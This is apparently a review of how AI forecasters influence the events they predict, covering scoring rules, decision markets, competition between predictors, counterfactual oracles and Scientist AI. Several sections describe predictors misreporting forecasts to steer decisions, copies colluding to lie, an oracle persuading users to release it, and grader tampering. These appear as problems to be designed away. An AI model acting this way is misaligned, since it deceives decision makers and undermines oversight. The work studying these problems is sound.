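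The only honest forecast can do more harm than a false one. If the function with a single fixed point at 0.8 describes a bank run, an honest newspaper forecast leaves an 80 per cent chance of a run, while a false announcement that there is no danger reduces the chance to 2.4 per cent. The false announcement is better for depositors and earns a better quadratic score, but the score takes no account of their welfare. In the mirror image of this example, the only correct forecast is 0.2, and the same rule gives the highest score to a report that a run is certain, which makes one 97.6 per cent likely.

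Honesty is still useful because a reader who can trust the number can decide how to respond, and a system that does not choose its answers for their effects is less likely to look for more effective ways to influence people. But the advice to ask an honest predictor only questions with a single, desirable fixed point is hard to follow in the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, where the forecaster knows the reaction function and the person asking the question does not. An editor would have to learn how depositors respond to every possible forecast before deciding whether it was safe to ask for one.

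## Do predictions conditional on the chosen action avoid the problem?

When a central bank's rescue threshold makes any single-number forecast of a run wrong, the newspaper can instead print two numbers: the chance of a run is 0 if the central bank steps in and 1 if it does not. Both stay correct whatever the central bank does after reading them. A forecast of what would happen if someone took a specified action is called a conditional prediction. Climate scientists make these when they estimate future temperatures under several levels of pollution. Hudson explains that conditional predictions help because a forecast affects events through people's response to it, so a forecast that already specifies the response no longer affects the outcome it predicts.

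But people ask for conditional predictions because they want to choose between actions, and a forecaster who supplies the numbers can influence the choice.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations could get conditional predictions from traders. Suppose a company must invest in either solar or wind energy, and it opens a market for each. If the company chooses solar, a solar contract pays $1 if the company makes a profit and nothing if it makes a loss. If the company chooses wind, the organiser cancels the solar trades and refunds the buyers. A trader who pays 60 cents for a solar contract therefore risks money only if the company chooses solar.

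*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as combining these conditional forecasts with a rule for choosing an action based on them. The obvious rule is to take the option with the highest price. Hanson extended the idea to government under the name "futarchy", in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and market prices would determine which policies were likely to raise it.

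### Talking down the better option

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that the obvious rule can reward lying. In their example, action A leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. A decision maker asks an expert about both, takes the action with the higher forecast, and pays the expert by the logarithmic score for that action's forecast. An expert who is honest about both gets A chosen and expects

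0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

An expert who reports 0.2 for A and the truth for B gets B chosen and expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The predictor benefits from lying because B's outcome is easier to predict. The lie also goes undetected because nobody tries A. B succeeds a quarter of the time, as forecast, and the decision maker never learns that A would have succeeded twice as often. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) attributes the problem to the evidence. If a decision maker always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action, the advice determines which results anybody can check.

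Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats good and bad outcomes alike) solves this problem for a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. Under any symmetric, strictly proper rule, the expected score for a correct forecast is lowest when the probability of success is 0.5, so the expert would rather the decision maker take an action that almost always fails than one that works half the time.

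In a market, traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast, so their incentive to misreport is slightly different. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind, and current prices put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, the organiser cancels the solar trades, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for correcting the solar price.

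*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) reports simulations in which software agents learned by trial and error to forecast for a decision maker who always took the action that looked best. Most learned to report much as they would have without the incentive to lie, but some learned to understate selected options, as Othman and Sandholm had predicted.

### Choosing at random

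Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if the decision maker gives each one some chance of being taken, however bad its forecast. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose that, in the example of A and B, the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time. The action with the higher forecast adds 0.9 × (its score/0.9) to the expert's expected payment, which equals its score, and the other action also adds its own score. The expected payment is therefore the sum of the two scores, whichever action has the higher forecast.

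Honest reporting now earns a score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Reporting 0.2 for A lowers A's part of the score to −0.916 and the total to −1.479. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for all questions equally if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

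The drawback is that the decision maker takes the action everybody expects to be worse in one decision out of ten. They can reduce this to one in a thousand, but then have to multiply the expert's score by a thousand whenever they take that action. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probability with which they would take it. For an AI system, very rare actions would also require a very large amount of training data.

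*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying instead for forecasts of something observable that stands in for the consequences. The energy company might ask about next year's wind and sunshine, which it can measure whatever it builds. The decision then has no effect on the score, so the company can always take the best option. But the forecasts tell the company about profits only to the extent that profits depend on the weather.

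### Paying for results

The company could also offer one expert a share of its profits and ask which investment to make. The expert then earns most by naming the more profitable one, and the company can follow the advice every time. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study payments that make an expert honest about both the best action and its likely result. A construction by Chen and colleagues yields a simple payment rule for two outcomes. If the expert recommends an action with a stated probability p of success, the decision maker pays 2p − p² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails. When the true probability is q, the expert expects to earn 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q, where it equals q². Recommending A honestly earns 0.25 on average, while recommending B earns at most 0.0625.

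This rule avoids the impossibility result because it is not symmetric, since a correct forecast of certain success scores 1 and a correct forecast of certain failure scores 0. Someone therefore has to specify which outcomes are good and, when there are more than two, how good each one is. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that it can fail if an outcome changes the decision maker's values or their ability to report them honestly. The method also works for only one expert, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to divide the credit among several. A more serious problem for an AI predictor is that rewarding it for results gives it a stake in what happens. Hubinger and colleagues raised the same objection to bonuses for chosen outcomes.

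### Why somebody chose the action

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight warns in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets can have all the problems of observational studies. Suppose half of a country's troubled banks are weak and half are basically sound, and the central bank's examiners can usually tell which.

| | Weak banks | Sound banks | All banks |
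|---|---|---|---|
| Share that the central bank rescues | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Failure rate if it rescued every bank | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Failure rate if it rescued none | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A rescue helps both weak and strong banks, but most rescued banks are weak, so 46 per cent of rescued banks fail, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Traders who cannot tell the banks apart should price failure at 46 cents given a rescue and 26 cents without one. These prices are correct conditional probabilities, but if the central bank mistook them for the effects of a rescue, it would stop rescuing banks, and the failure rate without a rescue would rise from 26 to 50 per cent.

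*Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses the 2016 American presidential election to describe a society that makes a wrong decision in this way. Dynomight later used the argument against futarchy itself in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Even if prices alone make the decision, so that no examiner's private knowledge can distort them, the fact that an option won can still carry information. Suppose a company will choose on Friday between project A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and project B, which is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. Traders put the probability that B will succeed at 0.59, and a test on Thursday will show whether it will. On Monday a contract on B is worth nearly $1, because after a bad test the company will choose A and refund the buyer. Yet if the company committed to B on Monday, B would succeed with probability only 0.59.

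Hanson replies that the distortion arises when the final decision reflects information that traders lack when they set the price. An organiser can reduce it by letting insiders trade and by announcing exactly when the prices will be used to make the decision. In the example, Friday's prices are a sound guide, unlike Monday's.

Another reply is to randomise. If a lottery settles a few decisions and the organiser cancels the trades on all the rest, the prices reflect what an action causes, because the lottery's choice does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Critics object that traders would tie up their money in contracts that almost always end in a refund. Defenders answer that an organiser could open a thousand markets, announce that only one, drawn at random, will count, and let traders use the same money in all of them.

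*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* takes the strongest position. It argues that futarchy confuses markets that only predict with markets that decide, and that no payment scheme can both reward causal knowledge and let people act on it. The second claim is too strong if taken literally, because under the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the decision maker can take the preferred action with a probability as close to 1 as desired. But the objection still holds in practice, because the payments become more extreme as that probability approaches 1.

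Traders may also manipulate the comparison. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers markets that judge a proposal by its expected effect on the value of a digital token. It describes ways for a proposer to raise the token's price in trades conditional on the proposal passing, without creating matching value for its holders. The defences need human reviewers, so such a system cannot yet run by itself.

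### Actions that are too coarse

Boeken and colleagues give a precise condition for when conditioning works. Let F be the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome. The forecasting problem is "forecast-invariant" if

P(Y | A, F) = P(Y | A),

so that for anybody who knows the action, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. They describe a situation by a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They prove that the diagram guarantees a correct conditional forecast exactly when the listed actions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. If one route stays open, somebody can construct a world that fits the diagram and makes every forecast wrong.

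For example, suppose a health agency forecasts the chance of a severe epidemic wave with and without a lockdown. Without a lockdown, the chance is 0.8 if people go out as usual, but any forecast above 0.5 frightens them into staying at home, which lowers the chance to 0.3. If the agency publishes 0.8 for "no lockdown", the true figure is 0.3, and if it publishes 0.3, the true figure is 0.8. The forecast is again self-defeating, because "no lockdown" covers two different reactions. The agency can fix this by giving a separate forecast for each reaction, with 0.8 for no lockdown and normal behaviour, and 0.3 for no lockdown and voluntary caution.

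A finer list of actions is not always available. When a central bank offers larger loans in response to a more alarming forecast, the forecaster has to list every loan size, and Boeken and colleagues prove their results only for separate, countable actions. Depositors are a harder case because the forecast of a run affects the same people whose behaviour it predicts, and a list of how many of them withdraw would already specify the outcome. Conditional predictions are much better suited to forecasts that affect the outcome through a few identifiable decisions, such as a rescue or a lockdown, than to those that affect it through the choices of many people.

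When the condition holds, it also removes the difficulty with retraining. If every action occurs at least sometimes, training once with enough data and a suitable model gives correct forecasts, and retraining doesn't change them.

### Getting the forecaster to report them

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a different forecast may get a better score. In the example of A and B, the expert lied only about the action that nobody took. Boeken and colleagues construct a case in which the forecast for the chosen action is wrong too. The true probabilities are again 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, but the decision maker now takes B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. The score is minus the squared error.

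| Forecasts for A and B | Expected score | Random choice a third of the time | The same, with scores divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.47 |

If the predictor reports 0.4 for both actions, the decision maker chooses B. B is so much easier to predict that even a wrong forecast of it scores better than a correct forecast of A. To remove this advantage, the decision maker has to choose at random occasionally and also divide the score by the probability of choosing the action it took, as Chen and colleagues require. This decision rule is contrived, but Boeken and colleagues prove that for any ordinary score that gives a higher value to a correct forecast of an easy case than of a hard one, some rule of this kind rewards a wrong forecast over a correct one.

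One of their two solutions builds on payment by results. Paying the expert 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one leads to the right action, but it does not reward accuracy, since an expert who puts A at 0.9 earns as much as one who puts it at 0.5. This solution therefore adds a small accuracy score, multiplied by a number Δ that is less than the difference in value between any two actions. Suppose the decision maker again takes the action with the higher forecast. A and B differ in value by 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2, and the accuracy score can be 1 minus the squared error. An honest expert expects to earn 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. An expert who overstates A at 0.6 expects 0.648, and one who steers the decision maker to B expects at most 0.4125. The decision maker has to know in advance which outcomes are good and roughly how much the actions differ in value. The forecast for B can still be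 wrong, as long as it stays below the one for A.

Their other solution, the penalty for inaccuracy alone, doesn't require judging which outcomes are good. For a conditional forecast, the payer estimates the penalty from at least two outcomes of the same action. In the contrived case, honest reports have an average penalty of zero, while reporting 0.4 for both actions has an average penalty of (0.4 − 0.25)², or 0.0225. But if the decision maker always takes the action with the higher forecast, an expert who reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B also has an average penalty of zero. The expert no longer gains by steering the decision maker to the worse action but doesn't lose by it either, so even a slight preference for B would be enough reason to lie. Making the expert lose by lying requires either random choices, which have the drawbacks already described, or a rival forecaster who can profit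 from exposing the lie, as in Hudson's approach.

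## Does competition between predictors remove the incentive to mislead?

In an example from Hudson, 90 per cent of a certain kind of intensive-care patient die with ordinary treatment and 20 per cent die with extra care. A hospital asks a predictor for both death rates. The predictor gets its best score by giving 90 per cent for ordinary treatment and an even higher rate for extra care. The doctors then withhold the extra care. As in the example of actions A and B, the predictor gains by steering the doctors to the more predictable outcome. Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and reward each only for being more accurate than the others.

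### Paying for the difference

When the decision maker takes an action with true probability of success q, predictor i has an expected score of

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ s(pⱼ, q),

where n is the number of predictors, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for that action, and s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The sum covers all the other predictors. If the action has an easily predicted outcome, everyone's ordinary score rises and the increases cancel. A predictor cannot change the amount it loses to the others' accuracy, so once the action is settled, it still does best by reporting q.

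Kilgour and Gerchak proposed this form of payment in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) to reward the better forecasters. Hudson applies it to forecasts that guide a decision.

Take the earlier choice between action A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and action B, which succeeds with probability 0.25. A single expert gained by reporting 0.2 for A. Now two predictors know the true probabilities, and the decision maker believes the higher forecast for each action. If one predictor reports 0.2 for A and its rival reports 0.5, the decision maker still takes A. Under the logarithmic score, the liar's ordinary score is

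0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = −0.916,

while the honest rival's is −0.693. The liar loses 0.223 and the rival gains the same amount.

| Predictor 1's forecasts for A and B | Predictor 2's forecasts | Action taken | Predictor 1's score | Predictor 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 | A | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.25 | B | 0 | 0 |
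| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.25 | B | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | B | 0 | 0 |

An honest predictor never expects a negative score, because no rival can have a better forecast for the action taken. The scores add up to zero, so each predictor must expect zero in equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own report. If both predictors understate A, either can switch to the truth, get A chosen and gain 0.223. If both overstate B, either can correct its figure and gain 0.253, because the other's exaggeration still leads the decision maker to take B. Neither pair of lies is therefore an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes A and both predictors report 0.5 for it.

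Basing the payment on the margin between the scores discourages exaggeration. According to *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the rival reports 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.71 will have the better score 70 per cent of the time. Under Hudson's rule, that forecaster loses slightly on average, because the defeats are by a larger margin than the victories. But a customer who hires whichever forecaster wins more often would reward the exaggeration.

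### What the theorems guarantee

Hudson calls a scoring rule and a decision rule "jointly quasi-strictly proper" if together they meet three conditions: it is an equilibrium for every predictor to be honest; every equilibrium leads to the decision maker's preferred action; and, for any given action, a predictor loses by misreporting its forecast for that action and cannot gain by misreporting its forecasts for the others. With two or more predictors, the zero-sum score meets this standard if the decision maker either believes the most favourable forecast for each action or picks one predictor at random and takes the action that predictor rates highest.

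Averaging the forecasts is more natural, but Hudson's guarantee for it covers only two predictors. The guarantee also assumes that which of two options is better does not change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. With more predictors, one acting alone may be unable to correct a false forecast that they all report. Suppose six predictors all report 0 for A and the true 0.25 for B. Even if one switches to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages are only 0.17 for A and 0.21 for B, so the decision maker still takes B. Five of them could gain by telling the truth together, and Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if they can form such groups.

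Another theorem shows that no other kind of symmetric score can give this guarantee for every set of preferences, except the same kind with an added term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Any remaining reward for an easily predicted outcome would give predictors a reason to steer the decision. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

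The guarantee is weaker for actions the decision maker does not take. Under the logarithmic score, both predictors could report anything from about 0.08 to 0.5 for B in equilibrium. If one reported 0.05, its rival could claim slightly more than 0.5, get B chosen and still be less inaccurate. Under the quadratic score, even a report of 0 is possible in equilibrium, because 0 is no further from the truth than 0.5 is.

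A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more actions can choose at random among the acceptable ones. Chen and colleagues' scheme required every action to have some chance of being taken, including disastrous ones. Hudson shows that with competing predictors, the decision maker can exclude the actions they would refuse to take if they knew the truth. Alternatively, the decision maker can always take an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. In theory this makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium, but in practice a tiny error in one forecast could lead the decision maker to take a terrible action.

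A decision-maker can handle a long list of actions with few comparisons. If someone choosing lunch asks only about restaurants, a predictor can still influence which dish they order. To cover every dish, the diner can split all the dishes into two halves, ask what would happen if they continued with each half, and repeat with the better one. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 dishes. If a separate predictor can predict which dish the diner will eventually choose, a single comparison between that dish and all the rest is enough.

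### Training with and without a rival

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker had random preferences and usually took the action that looked best. During training, the predictor got credit for its influence on the decision as well as for its accuracy, so it could have learned to manipulate the decision maker.

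Without a rival, the predictor became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. The problem was self-reinforcing because the worse the forecast for an action became, the more the predictor gained by steering the decision maker away from that action. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved both for the actions taken and across all actions, and utility kept rising.

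The rival was another copy of the same network. In one version, the copy made identical predictions and the calculation treated its score as fixed. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from one model. Both versions prevented manipulation about equally well.

Another experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as much as removing the credit for influence, because the two methods make nearly the same adjustments to the network. Training with dropout reduced it faster and further than removing the credit did, and gave the decision maker higher utility. The difference between dropout and the identical copy was not statistically significant. The main findings held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic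 score or added more predictors.

These results show that the objective works when a small network is trained on it with gradient descent. They are weaker evidence about the case that worries Hudson most, a capable system that searches for whichever answer will score highest. The decision maker in the main experiments also had some chance of taking each action, which is an easier setting than one where it always takes the action that looks best. Hudson suggests testing the objective next in a more complex environment, preferably with real data.

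### When one predictor knows more

The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one predictor knows them and the other, knowing nothing, reports 0.5 for both A and B. The decision maker averages the forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, the decision maker takes A, and both predictors score zero. If the informed predictor reports 0.2 for A, A's average falls to 0.35 and the decision maker takes B. The informed predictor then scores −0.562 + 0.693 = 0.131, because its extra knowledge gives it a higher score under B than under A.

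Private information also changes what a predictor should report. If the decision maker takes an action partly because a rival predictor rated it highly, the choice is evidence of what the rival knows. The predictor then does best by reporting the action's chance of success given that it was chosen, as in a decision market, but the decision maker may need a different figure.

In a report to Manifund, a funding platform that supported the project, Hudson wrote that differences in the predictors' information did not affect the simulation's results. But after working extensively on the theory, Hudson thought a general solution was unlikely without unrealistic assumptions. Using two copies of one model largely avoids the problem and saves the cost of training a second model, but it makes it harder to assume that the predictors act independently.

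### Collusion

*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows how forecasters who share their earnings can profit from false reports. Three forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Under an ordinary quadratic score, honest reports earn them a total of $1.84 if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If they all report 0.4, they earn $1.92 or $2.52, which is 8 cents more either way.

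Zero-sum payments prevent this when every forecaster is in the group, because the total is always zero. A smaller group can still profit. If only the forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.6 agree to report 0.4, together they gain 4 cents from the third forecaster. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) presents payment rules that prevent such deals from being profitable, but it assumes that forecasts do not affect events. With only two forecasters, zero-sum payments are enough, since whatever one gains the other loses.

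That protects the person who pays for the forecasts, but it may not protect the decision. If two copies of a model both falsely report 0.2 for A, each scores zero, the same as if both had been honest. The theorem excludes this outcome because either copy could gain by telling the truth while the other continued to lie. But identical copies answer the same question in the same way. A copy that took this into account would expect to score zero whatever it reported, so even a slight preference for B would be enough reason to lie.

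Training a model against a copy whose answer is held fixed rewards honesty, and Hudson's networks learned to answer honestly. But a simulation with small networks cannot settle whether a more capable model would keep treating its copy's answer as fixed, because that depends on how the model reasons.

### Many small forecasters

Competition can also discourage exaggeration in forecasts of a bank run, where conditional forecasts are of little use. Suppose a newspaper publishes one predictor's forecast, and a rival reads it and then submits a sealed forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use an imagined rival of this kind to measure regret, but here the rival is real. Under the zero-sum quadratic score, the published predictor loses a little if it announces that a run is certain and nothing if it publishes any of the three correct forecasts. It therefore has an incentive to publish a correct forecast,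 but not to choose the one that saves the bank.

A prediction market weakens the incentive in another way, by dividing the influence among many people. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market whose published forecast P is a weighted average of the traders' reports. A trader with weight w, who reports p, earns an ordinary proper score. In equilibrium, the trader's error is at most

w × |f′(P)| × |g(p)|/g′(p).

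This is the earlier limit on a single forecaster's error, multiplied by the trader's share of the market. For the coin whose probability of heads is 0.6 + 0.2P, equal traders under the quadratic score would produce these forecasts:

| Number of traders | Market forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.757 |
| 10 | 0.756 | 0.751 |
| 100 | 0.751 | 0.750 |

Large traders can make the market forecast less accurate. If one trader has half the weight and many tiny traders share the rest, the large trader reports 0.782 and the tiny ones report the true probability, 0.754. The market forecast is then 0.768, which is less accurate than most of the traders' own reports. A hundred copies of one AI system acting together would count as a single large trader and could push the forecast back to 0.833.

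Oesterheld and colleagues assume that every trader knows how the public will react, and they do not prove that an equilibrium exists. A market about the bank could also settle near any of the three correct forecasts, even if every trader were small.

Using a market to choose an action brings back the incentive to talk down the better option. Hudson reported finding a way to design decision markets without this incentive, but cut the result from the published paper for lack of space. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda, still describes making real decisions through such markets as a hard problem in general. It also describes a setting where people react to a market's forecast, and good equilibria arise only if some of those people are unlikely to trade in the market. For example, a depositor who has bet on a bank run has an extra reason to join it.

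## Can a predictor be built so that influencing events never pays?

Scoring rules and rival predictors change how much a forecaster can gain by influencing events. A designer can also try to ensure that a forecast's influence on events never affects the forecaster's score.

### Erasing some answers unread

One such design is Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle". After the oracle answers a question, a random device determines whether anyone will read the answer. Usually people do read it, but only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down. Occasionally there is an "erasure", and nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automatic process stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

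Suppose the erasure rate is 1 per cent and the question is about the same coin as before, which has a 0.7 probability of heads if no forecast is announced and 0.6 + 0.2p if a forecast of p is announced. The table uses the quadratic score.

| Report | Average score if every forecast were published and scored | Average score when erased | Expected reward with 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.580 | 0.00580 |
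| 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.00575 |
| 0.833 | 0.633 | 0.544 | 0.00544 |

An ordinary oracle scores best by exaggerating. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for the 99 in 100 forecasts that people read, so it gains nothing by influencing the coin. Its reward comes only from the unread forecasts, which leave the coin's probability at 0.7, so its best report is 0.7.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and some answer would persuade its users to release it. Under ordinary scoring, the oracle would give that answer if escape brought a higher reward. In the counterfactual design, it has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time anyone could be persuaded. The argument holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic grader.

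*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that, in machine-learning terms, an erasure means the developer has picked that question as a training example. The rest is ordinary supervised learning, with labels that the oracle's answer cannot affect. The timing is unusual because, in Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the choice comes after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot tell training questions from real ones, so it cannot behave well only on the training questions. A fixed set of old examples does not ensure this, because the world may have changed since they were collected.

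This assurance limits the training data to questions whose answers are erased. Erasing 1 per cent of answers yields 1,000 training examples from 100,000 questions. Erasing 10 per cent would yield ten times as many but would deprive users of one answer in ten, including some they badly need. The question must also have an outcome that a machine can check. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, the oracle can learn from an erased answer only if they give the treatment anyway.

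If users respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first also learns to predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. This can happen by accident if two newspapers run separate oracles with separate random devices. When one oracle's forecast of the coin is erased, the other's is nearly always printed. If the printed forecast affects the coin, both oracles' forecasts move from 0.7 to about 0.749, close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.75. Neither oracle gains from its own influence, but each learns from outcomes that the other has influenced. A shared random device that erases both answers at once would prevent this.

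### A forecast for people who never read it

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies, a small neural network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. It therefore learned to predict what a company's profit would be if nobody saw the forecast. Its error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because publishing a forecast raised the company's profit. Even if the network were perfectly trained, actual profits would be 30 per cent above its published forecasts.

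Heitzig considers it a basic flaw that the oracle's forecast assumes the people who consult it never learn its answer. They know when they ask that they will read it, so the assumption is already false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the forecast describes a situation they will not be in.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the forecast. In the earlier example of emergency loans, where a forecast of p makes the chance of a run 0.8 − 0.6p, a counterfactual oracle would output 0.8, the central bank would lend, and the chance would fall to 0.32. The forecast works very well as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. But a depositor who took 0.8 for the current risk would be badly misinformed, and a central banker could not use it to tell whether the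 loans will be enough.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also describes a version in which erasures occur only in the world model the system uses for planning. Users then get every answer. But the forecast is only as good as the system's model of a world without that forecast, and the system has no real erasures to learn from about that world.

### Which arrow the design cuts

Causal influence diagrams show why the oracle's incentives change. Each has one node for the system's decision, one for its reward, and others for relevant parts of the world, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves a simple test for diagrams with one decision. Roughly, a system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward. It can act on that incentive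 only if a path also leads from its decision to that part.

| Arrow | Ordinary oracle | Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Counterfactual oracle, answer erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the world | Present | Present | Cut |
| From the world to the reward | Present | Cut | Present |

An ordinary oracle's answer can affect events, and its reward depends on those events, so it can raise its reward by influencing them. A counterfactual oracle's reward depends on events only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer cannot influence them.

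In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw the same design as two parallel worlds. The answer affects the actual world, while the reward depends only on a counterfactual world where nobody reads the answer. They treat the system as an agent that maximises its reward, because they think this predicts well how capable systems behave. A real network might learn a different aim that happened to earn the same reward during training, and the diagram would not show this.

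The diagram can also omit an arrow. In the comments on the post about online supervised learning, Alex Turner pointed out that the grader is a physical machine. A system pursuing a good recorded score could try to tamper with that machine instead of predicting well. Storing the answer in protected memory and comparing it with the outcome by a simple formula makes tampering much harder, but a system that searched for ways to tamper and found none would still be worrying.

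### Ignoring one route to the reward

The same idea extends to systems that act. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example. Their method rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate that reward, the designer holds the delicate part at the value it would have had after some default action.

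In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1. The short path brings 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person would still be standing there after the push, so it expects no reward from that path and takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does use the short path, because it can benefit from the change but has no incentive to cause it.

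A forecaster should have no incentive to influence how readers react to its forecasts. One way to remove that incentive is to train it as if nothing were published. This produces a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if no one saw its forecast. Another way is to train with a stop-gradient, which treats readers' reaction to the current forecast as fixed during each update. This leads to fixed points, which are forecasts that remain accurate after readers react to them.

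A predictor with no incentive to influence events can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, treating visitors' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, and accuracy was almost as high. They still drifted because visitors in the simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. A bank with nervous depositors is not stable in this sense, because an honest forecast can make it fail.

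Measuring the right effect is also difficult. The designer needs to know what would have happened if an action had affected some things and left others alone. Farquhar and colleagues note that no experiment can establish this over more than one step without further assumptions. A simulator can calculate it, but someone must first build one that models the readers accurately.

### Training that ignores consequences

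Bengio and colleagues train on a fixed dataset instead of using erasures. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true given that dataset. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the research organisation developing the system, explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. He can forecast that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the forecast come true. The Predictor could benefit from influencing events this way only if its training depended on what happened after its forecasts, and consequence-invariant training rules that out.

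Before training, software labels measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs as facts, and almost everything else as a claim somebody made. For example, it records "the bank is insolvent" as a claim by a particular person on a particular date, and the Predictor has to judge whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions found in human writing. They specify what the labelling has to achieve but do not give a finished method.

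The Predictor still has to model its own influence, because users may ask about it. Bengio and colleagues want it to treat a published forecast as an intervention, meaning a change imposed on the world from outside. Suppose a newspaper's system considers what would happen if it announced a 90 per cent chance of a bank run. If it treated the announcement as evidence, it might infer that the bank's books must be bad, since a good forecaster would not otherwise have said so. If it treated the announcement as an intervention, it would change its forecast of what depositors do next but not its estimate of the state of the books.

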